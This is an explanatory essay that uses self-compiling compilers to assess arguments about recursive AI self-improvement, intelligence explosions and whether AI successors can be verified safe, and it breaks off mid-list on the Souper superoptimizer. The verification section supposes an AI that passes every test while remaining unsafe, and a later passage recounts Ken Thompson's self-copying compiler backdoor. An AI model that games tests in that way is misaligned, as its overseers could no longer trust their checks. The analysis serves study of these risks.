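# What self-optimizing compilers reveal about limits on recursive self-improvement

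## How a compiler compiles itself

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. An optimizing compiler also makes the resulting program faster or smaller. Since a compiler is itself a program, one written in the language it translates can compile its own source code, and this can produce a faster copy of the same compiler. Programmers have been doing this since the late 1950s, which makes compilers the oldest software that improves itself. This history bears on the claims that an artificial intelligence able to improve itself would keep improving at a growing pace, and that theorems about the limits of computation would stop it from checking the new versions of itself that it builds.

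### What an optimizing pass does

A compiler optimizes in passes, each of which finds every instance of some pattern in the program and replaces it with something more efficient. For example, a program might multiply a whole number x by 8. Processors store numbers in binary, where multiplying by 8 adds three zeros to the right-hand end, so 5 (101) becomes 40 (101000). Processors have an instruction for this, the left shift, which is usually faster than a general multiplication, so a pass can replace the multiplication with a left shift of three places.

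The replacement is safe because both instructions give the same answer for every value of x, even when the result is too long for the processor's 32 or 64 bits and the leading digits drop off. Division is harder to replace. Shifting a positive number one place to the right divides it by two, but the shift can give the wrong answer for a negative number. Division in C rounds toward zero, so −7 divided by 2 gives −3, while the shift gives −4. To get the right result, compilers add 1 to negative numbers before shifting, which takes an extra instruction or two.

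A compiler preserves a program's meaning if the program's results stay the same for every input, though its running time and memory use can change. Olsen's *The First Lisp Compiler* quotes the programmer Bernard Greenberg, who called this the compiler's contract, under which running the machine code must have the same effects and return the same value as carrying out the source code directly.

A pass can only make the replacements its author put into it. A superoptimizer instead searches possible programs for the fastest or shortest equivalent of a given piece of code.

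### The first self-hosting compilers

A self-hosting compiler is written in the language it compiles, so at first nothing exists that can translate its source code. One solution is to write the first version in another language. The Go compiler was first written in C and the Rust compiler in OCaml (Rickard, *Self-hosted Compilers and Bootstrapped AI*), and both are now written in their own languages. The other solution is to run the compiler in an interpreter, a program that executes source code without translating it first. Programmers at MIT did this around 1960 with Lisp, which John McCarthy designed for research on artificial intelligence.

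Robert Brayton, with David Park's help, wrote the first Lisp compiler between 1958 and 1961 in assembly language, which corresponds almost one for one to machine instructions. Meanwhile, Klim Maling wrote a compiler in Lisp, but the group apparently dropped it, arguing that Brayton's would obviously be faster. *Robert Brayton (1933-2025) and the first Lisp compiler* (McJones, 2025) takes this order of events from an older account that Brayton corrected. After Brayton left MIT, the assembly code was hard to maintain.

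An anonymous MIT memo, *The Compiler in LISP* (1959), argues for writing the compiler in Lisp, the option the group had passed over. Its writer expected to make many changes and found them easier to make in Lisp, "particularly major ones". The memo also plans a move to new conventions for how programs pass data. The existing compiler, version A, ran under the old conventions but could translate programs that followed the new ones. The writer would convert the compiler's source to the new conventions, making version B, and then have version A compile version B through the interpreter.

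Timothy Hart and Michael Levin completed a compiler of this kind for the LISP 1.5 system by 1962. They wrote it entirely in Lisp, so the interpreter could run it, though slowly. They ran the compiler in the interpreter with the compiler's own source code as input. This produced a machine-code version of the compiler, which went onto the tape that MIT distributed. In their memo, which Olsen quotes, Hart and Levin estimated that a compiled function ran about 40 times as fast as the same function in the interpreter and took up 70 to 80 percent of the space. Olsen attributes the size of the speedup to the interpreter, which was not especially efficient.

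Hart and Levin described their compiler as the first to have compiled itself by running in an interpreter. The qualification is needed because NELIAC, a compiler from the US Navy Electronics Laboratory, had already compiled itself in 1958, starting from a version in assembly language. Olsen mentions Donald Knuth's program RUNCIBLE as another possible earlier case.

The Lisp compiler already had a real optimizing pass, which Levin counted among his own contributions, McJones reports in *Remembering Michael Levin (1940-2025)*. Lisp programmers often write functions that call themselves. To find out whether an item is in a list, a function compares the item with the first element and, if they differ, calls itself on the rest of the list. Each call takes time and memory for bookkeeping. The pass replaced the call with a jump back to the start of the function, so the machine code ran as a loop.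 If the loop overwrote one of the function's inputs before computing the next value of another, it could use the new value where it needed the old one, so the pass first stored all the new values in temporary variables.

Even so, the interpreter and the compiler treated variables differently when several functions shared them, and Olsen notes that the compiler did not always accept code that the interpreter accepted. Programmers had to declare the shared variables by hand.

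### The three-stage build

Each time developers build a new version of a modern compiler in full, they repeat the step that Hart and Levin took. The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) is a widely used free compiler for C and other languages, and its *Makefile Targets* describes the procedure. Suppose a user has an old compiler and downloads the source code of a new one. The old compiler often "produces slow code", as OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC* puts it, and lacks the newest language features. GCC developers usually call this old compiler stage 0.

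The old compiler translates the new source code into a compiler called stage 1. Stage 1 contains all the new optimizing passes in that source code. But the old compiler generated stage 1's machine code without using those passes, so stage 1 may itself run slowly.

Stage 1 then compiles the same source code to produce stage 2, applying the new passes to the compiler itself. Stage 2 compiles the source code once more to produce stage 3, and the build compares stages 2 and 3 file by file.

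| Compiler | What built it | Optimizing passes it contains | Passes that shaped its own machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 | an earlier build | old | old or older |
| Stage 1 | stage 0 | new | old |
| Stage 2 | stage 1 | new | new |
| Stage 3 | stage 2 | new | new |

Stages 2 and 3 should be identical. Call the new source code S. It describes a function C that turns any source code into machine code. Stages 1 and 2 consist of different instructions, but both are translations of S, so if both translations preserved meaning, both compute C. Stage 1 compiles S to produce stage 2, and stage 2 compiles S to produce stage 3, so both outputs are C(S). Stage 2 may finish sooner than stage 1, but it gives the same output.

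The argument requires that the old compiler translated S correctly and that C's output depends only on its input. A compiler that wrote the time of day into its output would fail the comparison even if it translated programs correctly, and according to GCC's installation instructions, the files always appear different on a few systems. On other systems, the developers treat a mismatch as a potentially serious bug, since it normally means that stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly. If the old compiler miscompiled stage 1, they suggest turning off the passes responsible or adding a fourth stage.

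By default, where the system allows it, the build produces stage 2 without debugging information and stage 3 with it, then strips that information before comparing the two. A match therefore also shows that asking the compiler for debugging information does not change the code it generates.

A match is evidence of consistency but does not prove that the compiler is correct. If the new source code contains a pass that mishandles some pattern absent from GCC's own source, stages 1, 2 and 3 will all contain the bug and the comparison will still succeed.

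Mathematicians call a result like stage 2 a fixed point, meaning that repeating the process gives the same output again. A fourth or a hundredth stage would be the same file as stage 2. Likewise, once the LISP 1.5 compiler had compiled itself through the interpreter, running the compiled version on the same source should have produced the same machine code, only much faster.

A compiler moves past its fixed point when its source code changes. In *Compiler Quest*, Ben Lynn, who built a chain of tiny compilers from almost nothing, compares the work to gaining levels in a role-playing game. The first compiler's language is so awkward that Lynn can bear to write only a few improvements in it. Compiling those gives a slightly better language, which makes the next improvements easier to write, and so on. Lynn's *The Compiler Singularity* describes a compiler that can read its own source code, comments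 and variable names included, although the compiler before it cannot. Lynn had to write a script that strips out the comments and spaces, shortens the names and rewrites the notation so that the older compiler would accept the text. The tools improved at every level, but a person still supplied the new ideas.

### Recursive self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good described a process that would need no such person. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once a good enough machine exists, "it can be put to work designing an even better machine", and an explosion follows. The better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so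 an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

This is now usually called recursive self-improvement, a process in which a system's improvements to itself increase its ability to make further improvements. That increase is essential to the definition, because a program can get faster, produce better output, or get better at finding improvements, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in the others.

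Suppose a programmer invents a new pass and adds it to GCC. Stage 1 contains the pass, so it produces better machine code than the old compiler did. Stage 2 is compiled with the pass, so it also runs faster if the pass helps with programs that resemble compilers. Neither stage is any closer to producing another new pass, because the passes are defined in the source code and recompiling doesn't change it.

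A faster compiler can indirectly lead to new optimizations, because a programmer who spends less time waiting can try more ideas in a day, and a few of them may become compiler passes. The size of this effect depends on how much of the day the programmer used to spend waiting. The programmer still has to come up with the ideas, whereas Good's argument requires a machine that does the inventing too.

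### The halting problem

The theory of computation sets a different sort of limit. Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever, for instance because they are stuck in a loop. The halting problem is to find a method that can determine, for any program, whether it will halt. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such method exists. In a letter to *The Computer Journal* titled *An impossible program*, Strachey (1965) called the result "a well-known piece of folk-lore among programmers" and recalled that Turing had explained a proof of it in a railway carriage on the way to a conference in 1953.

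Strachey's proof takes a few lines. Suppose that someone has written a checker T which, given any program, always gives a correct answer to the question whether it halts. Then anyone could write a program P that works as follows:

1. P runs T on P itself.
2. If T answers that P halts, P goes into an endless loop.
3. If T answers that P runs forever, P stops at once.

Whichever answer T gives about P is wrong. But T was supposed to be right about every program, so T cannot exist. Every self-hosting compiler takes its own text as input, so P is not unusual in examining itself, though some readers feel that this is cheating. The blogger egdaylight recounts that several correspondents disputed Strachey's letter in the journal. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, later had a computer program check a proof of the theorem, stated for a simple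 form of Lisp. They supplied the definitions and the intermediate steps, and the program verified each one.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. An algorithm can still answer it correctly for many inputs. For example, whether a program halts is undecidable in general, but a program that only prints the number 5 clearly halts.

The halting problem rules out a compiler that always produces the shortest program equivalent to its input. Given a program that takes no input and prints nothing, such a compiler would output a single instruction that jumps to itself if the program runs forever, or one that just stops if the program halts. The output would therefore show whether the original program halts, which no algorithm can determine for every program. So however good a compiler is, there will be some program that a better one could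 make shorter.

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to semantic properties in general, which depend only on what a program computes and not on how it is written. Rice's theorem states that every semantic property is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. Giving the right answer for every input is a semantic property, and so is much of what one might want to know about a successor, the new version of a system that the current version builds, selects or approves.

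## The main views on what compilers show

People who write about AI have drawn different lessons from the compiler that compiles itself. Ted Chiang treats it as a typical case of self-improvement, Eliezer Yudkowsky as a special case whose limits would not apply to an AI, and Tim Tyler as a small part of a process that has always included people. These three disagree about how far self-improvement can go, while Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita and Adam Chlipala disagree about whether anyone can check the results.

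### Chiang: bootstrapping stops

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues against Good's intelligence explosion in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a March 2021 essay in The New Yorker. One of his examples is a compiler. Programmers call it bootstrapping when a compiler compiles its own source code. As the three-stage build shows, this can make a slow copy of the compiler faster, but only once. Chiang expects that AI programs will likewise be able to bootstrap themselves only up to a point.

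Chiang has other reasons for doubting Good's argument. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to the essay, quotes his example of a person with an IQ of 300 who has to work out how to turn an IQ of 300 into one of 350. Chiang sees no reason to think intelligence works this way. He also doubts that speed would be enough. If a program as capable as an average programmer ran 100 times faster for a year, he argues, that would be like locking an average person in a room with a programming task for a century.

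Chiang does think that recursive self-improvement happens, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole". *Until Its Time Comes*, another response to the essay, mostly endorses this view. People invent tools that help other people invent more tools. Ben Lynn's chain of compilers fits this description.

Such doubts are older than Chiang's essay. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that the idea of an AI that learns and improves itself indefinitely was already known as the "bootstrap fallacy", and that half a century of attempts to build one had failed.

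The reply to Chiang objects that a jump in IQ from 300 to 350 is needlessly large. A teacher at 300 might produce a student at 301, and fifty such steps would cover the distance. This works only if the steps stay the same size. If each step were half as big as the one before, even an unlimited number of them would add up to only twice the first. The reply's point about hardware is stronger. People can't attach a second brain to their own, but an AI system can use more processors as soon as someone supplies them. Recompiling a compiler adds no processors, so the compiler example leaves out one way an AI could grow.

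### Yudkowsky: the compiler keeps its function fixed

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had discussed the same example in November 2008, during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects that debate. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, enormous rise in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky agreed that this doesn't happen with compilers, but thought the reason was specific to them.

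An optimizing compiler must preserve a program's results. It has no information about what the program is for, so it cannot replace the program's function with a more useful one. If a chess program gives away its queen on move 12, the optimized version makes the same move but computes it faster. The same applies to the compiler's own code. After compiling itself, it makes the same choices about every program as before, so, in Yudkowsky's words, its improvements "do not improve its ability to improve itself". An AI that redesigned its own way of thinking would change the choices it makes.

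Yudkowsky noticed an exception for compilers that search for optimizations until they run out of time, because a faster copy of such a compiler would find more of them. He thought the extra improvement would be small, and estimated that a first gain of 20 percent would level off at a total of 25 percent.

*Sustained Strong Recursion*, which Yudkowsky posted a little later in the debate, compares the compiler to a person who buys a single bond and spends the interest. If that person earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If someone instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests four fifths of the interest, their fortune grows by 4 percent a year and doubles about every 18 years. To tell the two cases apart, Yudkowsky suggests giving each person some extra money and seeing whether their rate of earning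 rises permanently. It does so only for the one who reinvests.

Yudkowsky then applies this test to the computer industry, where, as Tyler had pointed out, engineers use computers to design faster computers. He asks what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with machines from ten years ago, or received machines from ten years in the future. He takes computer speeds to double every 18 months, and guesses that they would double every 19 months with the old machines and every 17 with the future ones. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that a cluster of old machines could do it, at a cost Intel would hardly notice. Neither had figures from Intel, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the test than as evidence about the industry.

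The result changes if the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. Let t be time on the calendar and y the time that the engineers experience. Measured in suitable units, the speed of their chips grows as eʸ, because progress now depends on how long they have worked by their own clocks. Faster chips also make their clocks run faster, so

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t),

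where C is a constant. As t approaches C, y grows without limit. The first doubling takes 18 months on the calendar, the next takes 9, the one after that 4.5, and all of them together fit into three years. Yudkowsky says that this could not really happen, since physics limits how fast a computer can be. He uses it to show how much the shape of a growth curve can change when the output of a process speeds up the process itself. The change can also go the other way. If research stops producing better chips, the engineers stop speeding up, and Yudkowsky gives this as the reason why self-optimizing compilers stall.

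Hanson replied that several kinds of growth often reinforce one another, and that many of these loops do not accelerate. If "recursion" means this particular change to a growth equation, it remains an open question which AI systems would have it. He also objected that the model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky's examples do not answer this, because he assumes the strong feedback in them and then works out what would follow.

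Yudkowsky knew from EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, that being free to rewrite its own rules is not enough for a program to achieve runaway self-improvement. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could change other heuristics or even themselves. For example, it started with a heuristic to investigate extreme cases and developed one to investigate cases close to the extremes. It designed fleets for a space war game called Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. Then it stopped improving, even though Lenat helped by pruning the heuristics, and he could not get it to improve again.

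Yudkowsky explains this by saying that EURISKO lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search. On his view, a system would need both the freedom to change how it thinks and enough understanding to change it well, which is a stricter condition than the remark about fixed functions suggests. In 2008 he had no example of a machine with both. He still thought a middling outcome was very unlikely. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he says that a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or "foom" when someone turns it on itself.

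### Tyler: the loop already includes people

Tyler (2008), in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, thinks that Good defined the explosion badly. Tyler argues that it needs only an intelligent system that can modify itself, not an ultraintelligent machine, and that people together with their machines are already such a system. For example, nobody could design a modern processor without a computer. Machines do a larger share of the work in each generation, so Tyler sees no reason to expect a moment when they suddenly take over.

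Tyler's main evidence comes from programming. When he started, he wrote everything in machine code on a computer with 32K of memory, and spent much of his time making programs fit. High-level languages removed that work. Tyler also points to refactoring tools, which rearrange source code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a function everywhere it appears. They let programmers attempt changes that would once have been too laborious. A shorter version of the essay also mentions compilers and programs that find errors and run tests.

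Compilers and refactoring tools both keep a program's function fixed, so on their own they have the limit that Yudkowsky described. Tyler's loop avoids this limit because a programmer uses the time saved to write something new. That makes the programmer essential, at least at first. Tyler expects people to leave the loop gradually, reviewing the machines' code less often as they come to trust it. He expects no jump in speed when the last reviewer leaves, because machines will already be writing most of the code. In *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* he adds that the "seed" of any take-off will probably be an existing company or organization, with people in it, which makes it hard to say when the process starts.

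Some later writers define recursive self-improvement in a way that fits Tyler's view. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts a process as recursive self-improvement even if people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fade. By this definition, compilers have taken part in recursive self-improvement for decades. Under the stricter definition, which requires each improvement to increase the ability to make more, whether compilers have done so depends on how much programmers gain from them.

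In December 2008, in the comments under Yudkowsky's post *What I Think, If Not Why*, Tyler imagined a machine that learns to optimize loops, the parts of a program that repeat. It could improve itself by applying the trick to all its own code, but only in one limited way, and it might then be stuck. Yudkowsky replied that this was his own point about self-optimizing compilers, and that Tyler had probably read it, forgotten it and then reinvented it. Tyler answered that his own essay on the subject dated from February and Yudkowsky's post on compilers from November.

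Tyler and Yudkowsky agreed about the compiler, and the argument moved on to insight. Tyler asked whether Yudkowsky took it for "some kind of boolean substance that you either have or you lack". Tyler had worked on refactoring tools, and he said that their understanding of code had built up over decades, in thousands or even millions of tiny steps, with no sign of a sudden gain. In *The number of insights before superintelligence*, he sees the same pattern in speech recognition, where hardware could not fully explain the slow progress. Hanson had made a similar argument about Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart led a skilled team that built tools to help it build better tools, yet the team did not become radically productive. Hanson argued that this was because tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and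 users.

Another commenter pointed out that people had written all the tiny steps in Tyler's evidence, working at human speed. The slow history of refactoring tools is therefore weak evidence about a machine that writes its own improvements faster than people could. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant an instant change. He cared about whether one project could improve fast enough to build up a lead over the others, and he thought a rise lasting two years would still be fast enough.

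### Gumbau Mezquita: no algorithm can certify the result

This leaves open whether the new version would be safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly capable AI infallibly, completely and tractably at once. An infallible, or sound, verifier never approves an unsafe system, a complete one never rejects a safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time, which for computer scientists means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

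If the system can receive inputs of any length, Rice's theorem is an obstacle to verifying that it behaves safely, because safe behaviour is a semantic property. Real computers are finite, though, and a machine with a fixed amount of memory has a limited number of states, so a verifier could in principle check them all. Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 making alignment decidable by restricting AI to finite machines that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

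Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about sentences of first-order logic, which describe a collection of things and the relations between them using words like "every", "some", "and" and "not". For example, the sentence "in any group of people of different heights, someone is the tallest" is true of every finite group, but false of an infinite group in which each person has someone taller than them. Logicians call a sentence finitely valid if it is true of every finite collection. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order sentence, whether it is finitely valid. No algorithm can even list all the finitely valid sentences.

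The proof turns the halting problem into a question about finite tables:

1. Take any program M with a given input, and imagine a table of its run, with one row for each moment and one column for each memory cell.
2. Write a sentence F stating that the first row is M's starting position, that each row follows from the one before by M's rules, and that M has halted in some row.
3. If M halts, its complete table is a finite collection of which F is true. If M runs forever, no finite table can contain a row in which it has halted. So F is true of some finite collection exactly when M halts.
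4. The sentence "not F" is therefore finitely valid exactly when M runs forever.

Suppose an algorithm could list all the finitely valid sentences. Anyone could then solve the halting problem by running M while watching the list, because either M would halt or "not F" would appear. The task gets easier if infinite collections count as well. Every first-order sentence that is true of all collections, finite or infinite, has a proof, so an algorithm can list these sentences by working through all possible proofs.

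Gumbau Mezquita reads the finite collections as hardware configurations. A verifier can determine what happens on any single configuration by exhaustive search, though perhaps not in any useful time. Chess, for example, is finite, but it has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for anyone to search. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a certificate for every possible configuration, and Gumbau Mezquita thinks an AI needs such a certificate because it may move itself to new configurations.

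The theorem rules out a single method that works for every sentence, but particular sentences can still be proved. For example, the sentence about the tallest person can be proved for groups of every size by going through the group one person at a time and keeping track of the tallest so far. A particular safety condition might have a similar proof that covers all sizes of hardware. If the engineers limit the memory of any machine that the AI may use, the number of configurations is finite again, although going through them could still take far too long.

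The paper then turns to self-modification, representing a round of self-improvement as a rule that takes one program and returns another. It assumes that what the new program computes depends only on what the old one computed, that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never gives an answer counts as unsafe and stays unsafe. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the rule preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of keeping the same status under the rule.

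Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be permanently certified as safe, and calls such systems narrow. On this account, having a second AI check the first would not help, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI must itself be a general AI that needs checking, and the same applies to each supervisor above it.

Testing cannot guarantee safety either. A system could behave well on test cases 0 to t and badly on all others, then change to pass each new case the testers add. It would pass every test at every stage without ever being safe. This is a valid concern about any verifier that only observes behaviour, but a verifier that examines the program itself can use proof instead. For example, a compiler author can prove that shifting x left by three places equals multiplying it by 8 for every value of x, without testing any of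 them.

Gumbau Mezquita says that no general theorem can show whether a particular self-modifying system will go wrong, but does not claim that such systems are unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that the result on self-modification need not apply if the designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes. Designers could also make the AI attach a proof of safety to each action. Checking a proof can be quick, but the AI would have to give up safe actions whose proofs were too long.

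### Chlipala: a proof that carries over

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who builds software with machine-checked proofs, started instead in 2026 with a case of self-improvement that people can already verify. Suppose someone has proved a compiler correct, meaning that for every program it accepts, the output behaves the same way as the input. The compiler is also a program, so if it can compile itself, the proof covers that translation too.

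If the compiler's first running copy, C₀, is correct, then every later copy is also correct, by induction. C₀ translates the compiler's source code, S, into C₁. Because C₀ preserves behaviour, C₁ behaves as S describes, and the proof about S shows that a compiler behaving this way is correct. So C₁ is correct, and the same reasoning leads from any Cₙ to Cₙ₊₁. The difficult mathematics, about what programs in the source and machine languages mean, is in the proof about S, which every round reuses.

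With an ordinary compiler this guarantee covers very little progress, since the three-stage build shows that nothing changes after stage 2. If a programmer adds a new pass, S changes and the proof needs a new part. Chlipala therefore proposes a harder test case, in which a compiler that compiles itself searches through many alternative programs and runs that search in parallel on many processors, as AI systems do. A faster copy could search further in the same time and produce a better next copy. The proof would still hold as long as it covered every output the search might return, since it requires the output to behave correctly but doesn't specify which correct program the compiler must pick.

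Chlipala thinks compilers suit this purpose because it is unusually clear what a correct one does, and because they matter commercially. Compilers such as XLA and Triton produce the code that runs AI models in data centres, so improving them saves hardware. Compilers can also go wrong in the way that people fear from AI. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could insert a backdoor into other programs and copy the code that does this into each new version of itself, leaving no trace in any source code. Researchers can study such dangers in compilers with little risk of catastrophe.

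Nobody has built the compiler that Chlipala describes. Few verified compilers can compile themselves (CakeML is the best known), and existing verified compilers do comparatively little searching or parallel work. Chlipala also warns that a proof guarantees only the properties in its specification. The induction is sound, but it shows only that the compiler stays correct after each round, not how much it improves.

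### Where they part

Chiang, Yudkowsky and Tyler all accept that an ordinary compiler gains nothing from being recompiled repeatedly. They disagree about whether an AI's gains would lead to further gains. The feedback factor k is the further gain that one unit of gain produces. If k is constant and below 1, the total levels off at 1/(1 − k) times the first gain, which is 10 times at k = 0.9 and 100 times at k = 0.99. A small increase in k therefore matters far more when k is already close to 1, so Tyler may be right that machines learn to program in tiny steps, and Yudkowsky may still be right that the results pile up quickly near the end. Slow progress in the past does not show how close k is to 1 now.

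Self-improvement also depends on how much gain is left, because even strong feedback stops when there is nothing more to find. A compiler has to keep each program's results the same, so it can't do better than the fastest equivalent program, and no compiler can find that program in every case. Chiang expects an AI to reach a limit of its own before long. Yudkowsky accepts that there are physical limits but puts them far above anything human. For compilers, at least, researchers can measure how much speed the existing ones leave unused.

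In the examples from 2008, people wrote the new compiler passes and refactoring tools. EURISKO wrote its own heuristics, but eventually stopped finding new improvements. An AI that writes compiler passes takes over the part of the work that Chiang, Yudkowsky and Tyler all assigned to people. If it only writes the same kinds of passes with less effort, it speeds up Tyler's loop for a while. Yudkowsky's case also requires better passes to make the AI better at inventing the next ones.

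Gumbau Mezquita and Chlipala disagree about whether undecidability limits a designer who can choose the successor. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem concerns an algorithm that must give the right answer about every program, but a designer needs the right answer about only one. The conclusion that only unchanging systems can have a lasting certificate does not follow from the theorem. Suppose, for example, that a program is safe if it answers every input with an even number. Each round, a rule adds 1 to all the program's answers if its answer to the input 0 is 0, and adds 2 otherwise. This rule meets all three assumptions. It turns the safe program that always answers 0 into an unsafe one that always answers 1. But a program that starts by always answering 2 will answer 4 in the next round, then 6, then 8. It never stops changing, and it is easy to prove that it will always be safe.

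A recompiled compiler is an even easier case because it still computes the same thing. It therefore belongs to the class that Gumbau Mezquita says can have a lasting certificate, and Yudkowsky expects no take-off from it for the same reason. The dispute is about successors that compute something new and better. No undecidability theorem prevents a designer from rejecting every such successor that lacks a proof of safety. But the designer will then reject some safe successors because nobody found their proofs, and if those include most of the better ones, improvement will be slow.

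## What a compiler gains by being run on itself

Repeatedly recompiling an ordinary compiler with itself soon stops changing it, but Yudkowsky made an exception for a compiler that searches for optimizations until it runs out of time. How far such a compiler can improve itself depends on the feedback factor k.

### A search against the clock

Let s(n) be the speed of the nth copy as a multiple of the original compiler's speed, so s(0) = 1. Every round starts from the same source code and lasts equally long. Yudkowsky assumes, unrealistically as he says himself, that twice as much searching finds twice as large a speedup. If the original compiler finds a speedup of k in one round, then

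s(n+1) = 1 + k·s(n).

In his example k is 0.2. The first copy is 20 percent faster than the original, so it does 20 percent more searching and produces a second copy that is 24 percent faster than the original. The third is 24.8 percent faster, and each further gain is a fifth of the one before. The speed approaches the value that another round would leave unchanged, where s = 1 + k·s, so s = 1/(1 − k) = 1.25.

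| k | Speed after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.248 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | none |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.31 | 4.64 | 18.5 | none |

Each gain is smaller than the last when k is below 1, the same size when k is 1, and larger when k is above 1. After three rounds, the rows for 0.9 and 1.1 still look fairly similar, so a short run of improvements is weak evidence of whether k is above or below 1.

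When a compiler is run on itself twice, both rounds start from the same source code, so the second mostly finds the same optimizations again, plus a few that the first had no time for. A 20 percent gain in the first round would grow to 44 percent only if the second found a further 20 percent that the first had missed.

In this model k also equals the first gain, so a compiler would have to double its own speed in the first round to reach k = 1. Real searches probably do worse, because they tend to find the easy optimizations first. If the first round gave 20 percent and each doubling of the search added only 2 percentage points, the total speedup would level off at about 20.5 percent.

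### Hanson's objection

*Sustained Strong Recursion* describes feedback in continuous processes as a change from y = F(t), where progress depends on time, to dy/dt = F(y), where the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. For example, a steady income A adds up to y = At, while money that earns interest at a rate A, all of it reinvested, follows dy/dt = Ay and grows as e^(At).

In Yudkowsky's bond example, someone who buys a $100 bond every year, whatever they earn, has no feedback, since a $10,000 windfall would not change what they buy. Someone who invests 0.1 percent of everything they earn does have feedback, though at 5 percent interest their income would take about 14,000 years to double. That growth is still exponential, whereas the compiler with k = 0.2 levels off, because the investor keeps every bond and buys more while the compiler starts each round from the same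 source code.

The equation also shows that when a search space limits how fast a compiler can become, feedback helps the compiler reach that limit a little sooner but doesn't raise it. Let y be the amount of searching done so far, in hours of work at the original speed, and F(y) the speed of the best compiler found by then, relative to the original. Suppose the compiler switches to each better version as soon as it finds one. If no version in the search space is more than 25 percent faster than the original, F never exceeds 1.25, so the search takes at least four fifths of the time it would have taken at the original speed.

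Hanson objected that a loop need not accelerate just because each kind of growth in it encourages the next. Suppose a 10 percent faster compiler makes programmers 2 percent more productive, which makes the next compiler 1 percent faster. Each compiler gain is then a tenth of the one before (k = 0.1), so the original 10 percent grows to only about 11.1 percent.

Yudkowsky answered that by recursion he meant the change from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y), not such a loop or accelerating growth. Hanson then asked how Engelbart's tools could be "not recursive enough", as Yudkowsky had put it, since an equation either has this form or doesn't. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had in effect bought bonds that paid little interest. His tools sped up engineering slightly, and the extra speed didn't produce many more tools. This reply concedes much of Hanson's point, because it makes the strength of the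 feedback decisive, and that strength has to be measured rather than inferred from the form of the equation.

### Profiles of the compiler's own runs

Compiler developers routinely go beyond the three-stage build by applying profile-guided optimization to the compiler itself. They build a version of the compiler that counts how often it takes each branch, run it on typical input, and then compile the compiler again using the counts. This lets the compiler place instructions that usually run together next to each other and concentrate optimization on the functions that run most.

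GCC can apply profile-guided optimization to itself, using the compilation of its own source code as the typical input. Its installation instructions mention a speedup of about 7 percent in compiling C programs, based on experiments with the old version 3.3. Facebook's tool BOLT rearranges finished machine code according to samples taken while the program runs. Its developers reported in 2019 that BOLT made GCC and Clang, another widely used compiler for C and C++, up to 20.4 percent faster even after profile-guided optimization and optimization across source files. Without those earlier steps, the gain was up to 52.1 percent. The BOLT figures are best cases, but they show that a mature compiler can still become considerably faster using information about its own runs.

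A second round should add almost nothing. The faster compiler still takes the same branches on the same input, so a new count of them would match the old one and produce the same machine code. BOLT's samples vary a little from run to run, which could change its output slightly, but there is no reason to expect another gain of similar size. The profile is like Yudkowsky's single bond. It makes every run of the compiler faster, but it doesn't help anyone find the next optimization.

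### Souper optimizes Clang

A superoptimizer comes closer to the compiler in Yudkowsky's exception, because it searches for replacements that nobody has written into a pass. *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) describes one called Souper, which runs as an extra pass in LLVM, the set of optimizing passes that the C++ compiler Clang uses. LLVM and Clang are themselves written in C++, with nearly three million lines between them, so the team could use Souper to optimize the compiler it runs in.

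Souper works on LLVM's intermediate code, a form of the program between source code and machine code. For each instruction that computes a whole number, the procedure is as follows:

1. Souper traces back through the instructions that the number depends on. It also collects facts implied by the program's branches, for example that x must be less than y at this point.
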